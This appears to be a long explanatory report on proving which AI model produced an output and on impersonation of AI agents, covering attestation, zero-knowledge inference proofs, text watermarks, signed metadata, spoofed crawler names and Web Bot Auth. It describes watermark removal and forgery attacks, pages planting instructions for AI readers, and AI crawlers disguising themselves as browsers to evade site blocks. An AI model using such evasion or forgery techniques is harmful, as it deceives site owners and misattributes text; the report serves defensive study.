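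The published hash must also match the named model. Anyone can calculate the hash of a model whose weights are public. For secret weights, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. This shows that the model has stayed the same, but not that it is the one named. If Gridway had served a cheap model as "Heron 3" from the first day, the hash would never have changed. Heron Labs could fix this by publishing the hash of the real weights, which wouldn't reveal the weights themselves. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes another remedy, in which an auditor tests the secret weights inside a protected machine and certifies the scores for that hash. A customer would then know how well the hashed model performs, whatever its name.

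No processor can verify that a hash belongs to a particular product name, because the company chooses which versions to sell under that name. "Heron 3" might cover a January version, a June version and a compressed version, each with its own hash. Heron Labs would have to list the hash of every version it sells as "Heron 3" and keep the list current.

Current deployments mostly protect privacy or the weights. Google's Private AI Compute, which noze dates to November 2025, admits a server only after checking its attestation against Google's internal values. This protects users' data, but it doesn't tell an outsider which model answered, because the values are internal. (Song writes that attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips, but noze says this service runs on them.) Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a related design in June 2025, in which a server receives secret keys only if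 its startup measurements match expected values. Heron Labs could use a similar design to stop Gridway from running Heron 3 on altered software, though Anthropic described the sketch as early research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's prompt. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a *zero-knowledge proof*.

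A small example shows how someone can check a calculation without repeating all of it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose that the table *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and that the input is (4, 5). The correct output is

(2×4 + 1×5, 1×4 + 3×5) = (13, 19)

The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows of *W* into one:

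3×(2, 1) + 7×(1, 3) = (13, 24)

Applied to the input, this row gives 13×4 + 24×5 = 172. The claimed output (13, 19) must give the same total when weighted by the random numbers 3 and 7, and 3×13 + 7×19 is also 172. If the provider had claimed (13, 20), the total would be 179 and the check would fail. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p* and each random number can take *p* values, a wrong output passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

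In a real proof, the checker never sees *W*. The provider proves that the combined row comes from the committed weights, and adds random masks to hide those weights. The "random" numbers used to combine the rows come from a hash of values the provider has already fixed, so the provider can't adjust false values to suit them.

These proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

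The FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a rival system of the same name. The figures for Attestable, a start-up, are early results that noze reported in August, when outsiders could not reproduce them.

| System | Largest model | Tokens proved per second, on one chip | Size of proof | Time to check | Cost relative to ordinary serving |
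|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 | 19 MB | 17 seconds | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | 19 seconds | 41 to 50 times |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion | 53 | 5 to 8 MB | Under a second | – |

The figures in the last column use different baselines, because Solberg compared Sable with his own serving software and Anthropic compared FlashProve with a widely used package. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is too expensive for every message to a free chatbot, but an auditor who checks one request in a thousand could afford it.

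The systems also prove different things. Solberg says FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but more loosely. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of tokens, which most chatbots use. Solberg has an interest in the comparison, but customers should still ask about these limits. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

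A more basic difficulty for both systems is that proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, while providers run models with rounded decimals that can change slightly from one run to the next. Anthropic and Solberg therefore prove statements about a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. If a provider serves the whole-number version, customers get a slightly different model from the one they know. Song points out that an honest provider serving the original will sometimes be unable to prove its own answer.

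Song, an independent researcher unconnected with Anthropic, proposes to check the original model by proving a random sample of its calculations to within a rounding tolerance. If a share *σ* of the work is false, all of *k* random checks will miss it with probability

(1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *σ* at one half and 105 checks, a provider's chance of cheating successfully in one attempt is 2<sup>−105</sup>. With 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, it rises to about 2<sup>−41</sup>. But under these default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the work every time and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, Song has produced a proof of this kind for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied another sampling method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only in a single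 run.

A checker who has a copy of the model can use TOPLOC, which takes less computation. The provider records compact hashes of the model's intermediate results, and the checker repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that TOPLOC and zero-knowledge proofs both need the provider's cooperation. The operator of a shadow API who profits from substituting another model has no reason to cooperate, so for now customers have only output tests. Once honest competitors offer proof, customers could treat a refusal to supply it as a reason to buy elsewhere.

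### Watermarks in the choice of words

A *statistical watermark* is a pattern that software adds to an output using a secret key. The software makes small changes to an image's pixels, or makes some words slightly more likely to appear in a text. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the best-known text schemes in 2023.

Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number that are green and *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the detection statistic is

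*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √( *T γ*(1 − *γ*) )

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green and that 70 of the 100 tokens in a text are green. Unmarked text would have about 50, so

*z* = (70 − 50) / √( 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 ) = 20/5 = 4

Unmarked text would score this high about once in 25,000 tries. That is convincing for one suspicious document, but a detector that scanned a million unmarked documents would wrongly flag about 40. Shorter texts give weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is still 70%, but *z* is only 1.8, and unmarked text gets at least 14 green tokens about one time in seventeen.

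Rewriting quickly weakens the signal. The mark depends on each token and the one before it, and if someone replaces half of the tokens at random, only a quarter of positions keep both originals. The expected number of green tokens falls from 70 to 55, and *z* falls from 4 to 1. An attacker who knows the lists can weaken the signal more effectively than random changes do. *MarkSec* (2026), a system for evaluating attacks on watermarks, describes an attack that identifies which tokens a watermark favours and rewrites the text to avoid them.

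A watermark also tends to identify a company rather than a model because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a provider may use the same watermark on several models. A shared watermark wouldn't show whether Heron Labs had answered with Heron 3 or a cheaper model of its own.

### Forged watermarks

Someone who knows enough to remove a watermark can also forge one. An attacker who favours the green tokens can make another model's text look like Heron 3's, and a detector will then wrongly attribute it to Heron Labs.

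Watermarks have become easier to forge. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained a small model of 4 billion parameters to imitate a watermark called PF. After training on 100 pairs of texts, the model succeeded in 62.0% of its forgeries, compared with 6.0% for an older method given 10,000 examples. Anyone could collect 100 examples, though this result covers only one watermark and others may be harder to forge.

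*DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that forges a watermark without working out the lists. A model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark, so the attacker trains a model on the victim's answers and can then strengthen the inherited mark without visibly harming the writing. If a start-up distilled Heron 3 and its model inherited the mark, a detector might attribute the start-up's outputs to Heron Labs, even though nobody intended a forgery. A watermark is therefore poor evidence of who produced a text, though finding one in a rival model's text is useful evidence of copying.

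The simplest forgery starts with genuine text. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, in which someone changes a few words of watermarked text or inserts hate speech into it. Suppose an attacker adds a ten-token insult to the 100-token text above, and five of the new tokens are green by chance. The text now has 75 green tokens out of 110, and *z* falls only from 4 to 3.8. The detector still attributes the whole text, including the insult, to the original model.

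Developers can't easily prevent piggyback forgery, because a watermark that survives honest editing also survives malicious editing. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes a partial solution that uses two watermark signals, designed to reveal such a forgery and help trace it. For now, a positive watermark test shows that some of the text probably came from a watermarked model or an imitation of one, but not that the company behind the model is responsible for every sentence.

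### Signed metadata

Software can also attach a signed record to a file. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When an image generator creates a picture, it writes a record that lists the tool, its actions, whether AI was involved, and a hash of the picture. It then signs the record with a private key, and a certificate connects the key to a company. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone edits the picture or moves the record to another picture, the hashes no longer match.

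Anyone can remove the record attached to a picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites discard such data when a user uploads a picture, so a missing record is not evidence that a person made the picture. Some tools also add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. This can restore the record after a screenshot, but it has the same weaknesses as other watermarks.

Forging a signature is impractical without the private key, so forgers try to get a trusted device to sign something false. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user made it sign an image it hadn't taken. The reliability of a signed record therefore depends on the signer's honesty and security. The signer also decides how much detail to include. If Hamper made pictures with another company's model, it could list itself as the tool and note that AI was used without naming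 the model.

### What each method can identify

| Method | Does it survive copying? | Who can check it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | No, unless the server signs each answer and the text stays exactly the same | The customer on the attested connection, or anyone if the answer is signed | The exact weights, and the model's name if its developer has published the hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only as a separate file, with the exact prompt and answer | Anyone with the proof, the prompt and the commitment | The exact weights, or a whole-number version of them |
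| Statistical watermark | Yes, but heavy rewriting removes it | Someone with the secret key, or with access to a detector | Usually a company, and sometimes the wrong one |
| Signed metadata | In an exact copy of the file, but not in a screenshot | Anyone | The signer and the tool it names, or only "AI" |

The most precise methods produce the evidence that is easiest to separate from an output, so the choice of method depends on who is checking. A newspaper with an anonymous picture can check only for marks, and should treat any it finds as leads. A company that buys access to a model can demand attestation, which is practical now and adds a few percent of overhead. It could also request occasional proofs from developers willing to supply them.

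Marks would be of little use in the candle case, because an order for "12 boxes" is too short to carry a watermark. A signed answer from Gridway's attested server could help a great deal in locating the fault. If the signed text was an order for one box, Heron 3 got the quantity right and the fault lay in Hamper's code or a later step. If it was an order for twelve, engineers would next check the exact prompt to see whether Heron 3 had misread the request or received the wrong number.

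## Look-alike agents, extensions and accounts

Few people check who made an agent before installing it. They rely on a familiar name or a listing in an official store, and an impersonator can copy either. In this section, "source" means the company or project behind an agent, an add-on or an automated visit to a website.

### Clawdbot, Moltbot, OpenClaw

In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It was first called Warelay, according to the change history that Willison extracted from the code. By the time it became popular it was called Clawdbot, a pun on a lobster's claw and Anthropic's Claude.

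The two names sound alike. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview with Steinberger, renders Clawdbot as "ClaudeBot", even though the conversation is about the difference in spelling. ClaudeBot is also the name of Anthropic's crawler, which collects web pages for the company.

In January 2026 Anthropic asked Steinberger to change the name. He told the podcast that Anthropic's first email was friendly, but that the company wanted a quick change. He asked for two days because he needed matching web domains and account names. A second email said the lawyers were getting uneasy, and he settled on Moltbot, though he didn't like it. A chronicle on OpenClaw's documentation site gives a shorter timeline, with the email arriving at 5 a.m. on January 27 and a decision by 6:14.

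Strangers then took the old names almost as fast as Steinberger gave them up.

1. On X, he renamed the project's account, which freed the name Clawdbot. He had an empty second account ready to claim it, but in the five seconds he needed to switch windows, someone else took it. The new holder used it to promote crypto tokens and spread malware.
2. On GitHub, which hosts the project's code, he renamed his personal account by mistake. He noticed after about 30 seconds, but someone already had his username and was spreading malware under it.
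3. On npm, a registry from which programmers install software packages, he had reserved an account but not the main package name. Someone took the name during the minute or so that his upload needed.

Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that bad actors briefly hijacked Steinberger's accounts. Steinberger says they mostly took account names he had abandoned, which requires no password. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* adds that they promoted a token called $CLAWD to the project's more than 60,000 followers. The promotion probably reached fewer people than that, because followers normally stay with an account when its owner renames it. The more likely victims were people who searched for the old name or clicked an old link. Steinberger's contacts took a few hours to repair the damage at GitHub and about a day at X.

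Also on January 27, an add-on called "ClawdBot Agent" appeared for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Eriksen explains in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* that the real project had never published a VS Code add-on, so the attackers claimed the name first. The fake add-on worked as a coding assistant and connected to seven AI providers, but it also quietly installed software that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Microsoft removed it soon after Eriksen's company reported it.

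On January 30 Steinberger changed the name again, to OpenClaw. The Information attributes both changes to legal threats from Anthropic, but he says the second was his own choice. This time he planned in secret. He had trademark searches done, called OpenAI's chief executive to ask whether the name was acceptable, invented decoy names, and paid $10,000 for a business account on X so that he could claim an unused handle. Almost nothing went wrong with the accounts, but other people launched an $OPENCLAW token within minutes, and accounts with X's business badge promoted it. Someone also copied the project's website and used the copy to spread malware.

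Anthropic's objection was reasonable, since people who heard the name could easily think that Anthropic made or approved the agent. But the renaming replaced that mistake with a worse one, because users who trusted the abandoned name could get malware, while those who wrongly connected Clawdbot with Anthropic still got Steinberger's software. The attackers behind the fake add-on were probably exploiting the agent's popularity and would have acted without any renaming, since the security certificate for one of their web domains was issued on January 10, before the name changed.

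Steinberger also had to give the old domains to Anthropic and could not redirect visitors to the new site. He feared that people who reached a dead page would search for the old name and find a malicious copy. Anthropic had a good reason to refuse a permanent redirect, because it would have let the project keep profiting from the disputed name. A notice of the new name, left up for a few months, would have protected users with little burden on Anthropic.

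### What the victims relied on

| Form of impersonation | Example | Cue that misled the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | Clawdbot and Claude | The sound of the name |
| Fake extension | "ClawdBot Agent" | A familiar name on an add-on that worked |
| Fake package of instructions or tools | Harmful "skills" for OpenClaw | A listing in the official registry and convincing documentation |
| Seized account name | The old Clawdbot name on X | A name that had been genuine |
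| Fake staff profile | A "Head of Engineering" on GitHub | A job title |
| Cloned website | The copy of OpenClaw's site | The design of the page |
| False user-agent string | A scanner that calls itself ClaudeBot | A line of text in the request |

The skills were the most numerous fakes. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that security researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between January 27 and February 1, in OpenClaw's own registry and on GitHub. The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as programs for trading cryptocurrency.

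Careful reading would expose only some of these fakes. Ines could notice that "Hampr" lacks an "e", but if someone seized Hamper's own account name, the spelling would be correct and the name she remembered would take her to the thief's account. Trying the product first doesn't help much either, because the fake VS Code add-on did what it promised.

### How often web visitors give a false name

The user-agent string is the easiest of these cues to measure. Several AI companies publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so a website can check whether a visitor's address is listed for the crawler named in its user-agent string.

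HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) applied this check to two weeks of its customers' traffic in July 2025. It covered 16 crawlers and classed 5.7% of the requests as false. Nearly all of these used one name, ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for someone using ChatGPT. Each day brought about 2.0 million false requests under that name and 10.1 million genuine ones, so the false share was

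2.0 / (2.0 + 10.1) ≈ 16.5%

or one in six. Most of the false requests came from the same Microsoft network as the genuine ones, some from addresses close to OpenAI's listed ranges. This could be clever disguise, as HUMAN believes. However, the three nearby addresses it gives as examples all end in ".0", as addresses do when software blanks the last number for privacy. If HUMAN compared blanked addresses with OpenAI's list, it counted some genuine requests as false.

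HUMAN's competitor DataDome reports much lower rates. Its *AI Traffic Report* found 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's crawler in early 2026, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of any crawler in February, at nearly 2.4%, so ChatGPT-User's rate was at most about a seventh of the one HUMAN reported. The two companies have different customers and measured at different times, and both sell protection against false visitors. A cautious reading is that a few percent of requests in a famous crawler's name are false, but the rate for any one name is very uncertain.

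Even a small share of fake crawler traffic can be dangerous. The security company GreyNoise recorded 824 addresses that used six AI crawler names between July 28 and August 23, 2026, and none were on the address lists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Perplexity. The visitors asked for files that hold passwords and access keys, which a real crawler has no reason to read. Their ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly. In 263,849 sessions they called themselves Google-Extended, which no Google crawler does, because site owners use that label only to opt out of AI training. GreyNoise saw only the requests, so its figures don't show that anyone obtained a password.

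DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that the company visited 698,214 websites under the false name ChatGPT-User. The sites let it through in 79.7% of cases and stopped it in 17.8%. Some of the sites that let it through may admit every visitor, whatever its name, and the test had no comparison with an ordinary browser. It therefore doesn't establish DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of sites can't tell a real agent from a fake.

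Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, made that comparison on 10,000 popular sites by sending requests that differed only in the name they gave. Requests using the name ChatGPT-User received the same page as a Chrome browser on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The AI name therefore hurt access more often than it helped. Many of the refusing sites do seem to check addresses, since Anthropic's real page-fetching software received 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation of it had been refused.

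These refusals give honest agents a reason to pose as people. Security Boulevard's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) traced one question to xAI's chatbot Grok and found 16 requests from 12 addresses, all disguised as ordinary browser traffic. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the network company Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of making 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million under its own name. Amazon is suing Perplexity over a similar allegation.

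A site owner can be wrong about which AI system a crawler supplies, even when the crawler uses its true name. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced chatbots' answers to the crawlers that had collected the text. Claude's answers used text collected by Bravebot, another company's search crawler, so an owner who blocked only Anthropic's crawlers could still find the site's text in them.

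### When an agent is the one deceived

A program that compares names letter by letter will never mistake "Hampr" for "Hamper", but an agent built on a language model might, because it reads names and descriptions and picks whatever seems to fit the task. The agent is deceived, in the sense that matters to its principal, if a false sign of who made something leads it to choose something the principal did not ask for.

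Labels may influence such choices. Models in the AgentProv tests favoured some equally suitable tools over others, and AI judges in the label-swapping experiment scored writing differently when the company name on it changed. Both experiments show that an agent can favour a name, but neither used look-alike names, so they don't measure how often a misspelled name would deceive an agent.

A website can also deceive an agent by recognising its name and showing it a page that no person sees, which Chen and colleagues call *agent-targeted cloaking*. This is hard to measure because advertisements and headlines change between any two visits. Their software therefore loads each page twice as a Chrome browser, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and once as an agent, *a*. It splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates the difference *δ* between two texts, which is one minus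 the share of runs they have in common. The score is

Δ = min( *δ*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *a*), *δ*(*r*<sub>2</sub>, *a*) ) − *δ*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>)

If the two browser visits differ by 0.10 and the agent's page differs from the closer one by 0.45, Δ is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. A third browser visit, made at a random point among the others, shows how large Δ can get by chance. The researchers set the threshold so that chance alone would flag at most 1% of sites. A comparison without this step flagged 7.2%.

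For now, websites are much more likely to turn an honest agent away than to trick it. Chen and colleagues mostly found sites refusing agents, and rarely found pages with text written only for AI models. They also cite two web scans that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions aimed at AI readers, but most of the instructions were crude, and the models tested mostly ignored them.

The rare cases are still worrying because the person affected has no way to notice. When websites showed search engines a false page in the past, users discovered it as soon as they clicked the link. But if a candle shop showed Hamper one description and people another, Ines would read only Hamper's summary. Hamper's maker could help her by saving a copy of the page the agent saw.

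### Who is confused when software buys?

IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that trademark law's confusion test has no person to apply to when ChatGPT or Claude does the shopping. On this view, software reads reviews and prices, has no brand loyalty and doesn't mistake one running shoe for another. The brand's owner would therefore have no case, because nobody was confused.

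According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Agentic AI* (July 2026), the relevant consumer is probably the person who writes the instruction. If she asks for a particular brand and a look-alike arrives, she may be confused when she opens the box. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Iconix* that confusion after a sale can support an infringement claim, though courts in other countries may not agree.

Bird & Bird also points to *Google France*, a European case about companies that paid a search engine to show their advertisements when someone typed a rival's brand. The case established that using a trademark can infringe even if only a machine processes it. But the court still asked what a person seeing the advertisement would think about its source, so the case is weak support for a trademark claim in which no person is misled.

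The reply is stronger for some purchases than for others.

| Ines's instruction or choice | What happens | Is a person likely to be confused? |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy Wickford candles" (an invented brand) | A look-alike arrives and she takes it for Wickford | Yes, on delivery |
| "Buy Wickford candles" | A look-alike arrives and she notices | Probably not, although she has the wrong goods |
| "Buy the cheapest candles" | An unfamiliar brand arrives | No |
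| She installs Hampr, believing it to be Hamper | Hampr does all her later shopping | Yes, before the first purchase |

The second row shows the main gap in trademark law. A seller could use Wickford's name to attract the agent, then deliver goods that nobody would mistake for Wickford's. Ines could ask for a refund, but Wickford would have lost a sale and might struggle to find anyone who was confused. The last row shows that trademark law will still have consumers to protect, because somebody has to choose the shopping agent, and a mistake in that choice affects every later order.

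IPWatchdog's claim that software can't mistake one product for another can also be tested. An expert could give an agent the same shopping task several hundred times, with a look-alike brand in half the trials and a clearly different one in the rest, and subtract the second error rate from the first, as in a survey of people. The result would apply only to that model and those instructions, and a court might decide that an agent's errors aren't evidence of how a human consumer would respond. Wickford could at least learn whether it was losing sales to the look-alike.

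## Cryptographic identity for agents

A website can check which company an agent comes from if the agent signs its requests and the company publishes the matching key on its web domain. The main system for this is *Web Bot Auth*. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many other companies' websites, proposed it in May 2025 and began using it that July, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). In September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the design as a draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). A separate kind of signed statement, called a delegation credential, connects the agent to its principal, the person or organization it acts for.

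### How an agent signs a request

A request to a website has a first line, several labelled lines called headers, and sometimes a body, such as a filled-in order form. Web Bot Auth adds three headers. It uses a general method for signing web messages that the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421.

Suppose that Hamper's maker owns the domain hamper.example and publishes its public key in a file at a fixed address there. When Hamper orders Ines's candles, it might send this request, with the key and signature shortened and one long header split over several lines:

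```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: candleshop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://hamper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;
    expires=1796126460;
    keyid="k7Qe...w1s";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rd4x...Cg==:

{"item": "candles, box of 12", "quantity": 1}
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| POST /orders | The method (sending data) and the path (the page that receives it) |
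| Host | The shop's domain |
| Signature-Agent | Where the shop can find Hamper's keys |
| The list in brackets | The parts that the signature covers: the method, the shop's domain ("@authority"), the path and the Signature-Agent entry |
| created, expires | The start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since 1970, here one minute apart |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, which tells the shop which key to use |
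| tag | A label that separates Web Bot Auth signatures from other kinds |
| Signature | The signature itself |
| The last line | The order, which this signature does not cover |

To sign, Hamper's software writes the covered parts in a list, *B*, and adds the times, the keyid and the tag at the end. It then computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *B*) and sends *s* but not *B*. The shop's software has to rebuild *B* from the request it received, so if any covered part has changed, the list will differ and the check will fail. The full check has four steps.

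1. The software reads the three headers and rejects a signature that has expired.
2. It looks for a stored copy of the key from hamper.example. If it has none, it fetches the key file over an encrypted connection.
3. It rebuilds *B* and runs Verify(*pk*, *B*, *s*).
4. It marks the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and applies the shop's own policy. "Unverified" means that the software couldn't get the information it needed, for example because hamper.example was offline.

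Meunier and Major describe a mistake in the second step that would let an attacker impersonate another agent. Suppose the shop's software files keys by keyid alone. An attacker visits once under its own domain, so the software stores the attacker's key. The attacker then sends a request that names hamper.example but is signed with the same key. The software finds the key, verifies the signature, and logs the request as Hamper's. Hamper's maker could not detect this, because the shop never contacts Hamper's domain. The draft therefore requires software to store each key together with the address it came from.

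A shop can run these checks itself or leave them to the network in front of its site. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise later requests if the check fails. That is reasonable for a product page, but a shop should check the signature before accepting an order.

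### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser under the name chatgpt.com. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check these signatures automatically. Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent under the name agent.bot.goog. It calls this an experiment and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses too, because it doesn't sign every request.

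Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out a browser for agents called AgentCore Browser. AWS signs the browser's requests, and Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN check them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025). Cloudflare also signs requests from its own platform, according to its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). In August 2026, PPC Land described an address list for Anthropic's crawlers. The list contained 23 address blocks in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with no labels to tell one crawler from another.

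Even a verified agent can have a confusing name. On its help page, OpenAI calls the product "ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser", but site owners must look for "ChatGPT Agent" in Akamai's settings, and for "dots, OpenAI" or "ChatGPT Operator" in Cloudflare's, depending on the menu. All these labels refer to traffic signed under the same domain.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". In the example, someone whose private key matches a public key on hamper.example signed a POST request to the shop's orders page.

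The shop still learns nothing about Ines, what she wanted or the model, and it can't tell runs of Hamper apart if they share a key. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks OpenAI's agent as an "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. The key belongs to OpenAI, so it doesn't identify which of those users gave the instruction.

The signature may not even identify the product. Cloudflare reported in a post on agent registries that AgentCore Browser used one key for the whole service, with plans for separate keys for each customer. DataDome published a sample AgentCore request in which the key's address is on Amazon's domain. If Hamper used that browser, the shop would know that the request came through Amazon but would need other information to connect it to Hamper.

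A valid signature also doesn't show that an agent's operator has good intentions. AWS (2025) announced that its website firewall now automatically allows verified AI agent traffic, which makes identity a reason for admission. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a safer policy, in which Cloudflare keeps checking whether verified bots follow a site's stated crawling rules and slow down when its server reports too many requests. Signatures make such checks more useful because a site can link an agent's visits even if the agent's internet address changes. But a badly behaved operator can start again under a new domain, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this.

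### Replay, unsigned parts and stolen keys

In a *replay*, someone copies a genuine signed request and sends it again. The encrypted connection hides the request from most outsiders, so a replay is more likely to come from someone who handles the shop's traffic or can read its logs. That person could place a second order during the minute that Hamper's signature is valid. They could also change the quantity from 1 to 12, and the signature would still verify because it doesn't cover the request body.

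Hamper's maker can close that gap by adding a Content-Digest header, which holds a hash of the body, and signing that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional, since most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. A shop that takes orders from agents should require this signed header.

The draft requires less than the example shows. A signature may cover only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent entry, as in DataDome's sample from Amazon. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to any request to that site until it expires. The signature on a ChatGPT request that Willison captured in August 2025 also covered the method and path, and it lasted an hour.

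A site can block replays if each signature includes a *nonce*, a random value meant for one use, and the site rejects any value it has seen before. If a site receives *r* signed requests per second and each signature lasts *L* seconds, it has to remember about

*r* × *L*

nonces. At 1,000 requests per second, signatures that last 24 hours, the longest life that Meunier and Major recommend, would require a memory of 86.4 million nonces. With one-minute signatures the number falls to 60,000. Every server that accepts requests must also share the list, or an attacker could use the same signature once at each. Cloudflare makes no such check and suggests a life of about a minute instead, according to Rijo. Meunier and Major had recommended nonces for all agents in a March 2026 version of their design, but the September draft adds no such requirement to RFC 9421.

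Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared RFC 9421 might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. Both ends of the connection can calculate a value that no other connection shares. If the agent includes this value in *B*, a signature copied to another connection will not verify.

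Tying a signature to the connection, as proposed, would require giving the software that checks signatures access to the connection's secrets. Meunier and Major deliberately avoid this so that sites can add Web Bot Auth without changing their encryption software, and so that a signature still works after a proxy passes the request on. Their September draft therefore doesn't include the tie. A short expiry time is probably enough for reading public pages, but payments justify the extra work.

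A stolen private key is worse than a copied request, because the thief can sign new ones. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. Hamper's maker can only remove the public key from its file and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy. If it takes *D* hours to notice the theft and sites keep a copy for up to *C* hours, the thief has as long as

*D* + *C*

hours. The draft's sample key file lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a theft noticed after three hours could do damage for 27. A shorter storage time reduces the danger but makes sites fetch the file more often.

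Sites must also keep a stored key if they can't reach the file, because otherwise a brief outage at hamper.example would make every site stop recognising Hamper. However, this rule might let a thief who could knock the domain offline keep the stolen key working for longer.

### A look-alike with valid keys

The fraudster behind Hampr could register hampr.example and pass every check, because the requests do come from that domain. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a successful check doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest or is the company people have in mind.

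The shop's software compares addresses character by character, so it distinguishes hampr.example from hamper.example. But the shopkeeper could approve the wrong address after a quick look when she decides which agents to allow. The software would then admit the impostor on every visit and mark it as verified. To prevent this, she should copy the address from Hamper's official documentation and treat any other address as unknown, even if it looks similar.

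A real and well-known domain can mislead her too. By default, an agent's keys are at a reserved address that only the domain's operator should control, but the draft also lets an agent point to a key file elsewhere on a domain. The encrypted connection proves which domain served that file, but not who put it there. If a file-hosting company lets customers publish under its own domain, a customer could upload a key file and sign under an address that begins with the company's name.

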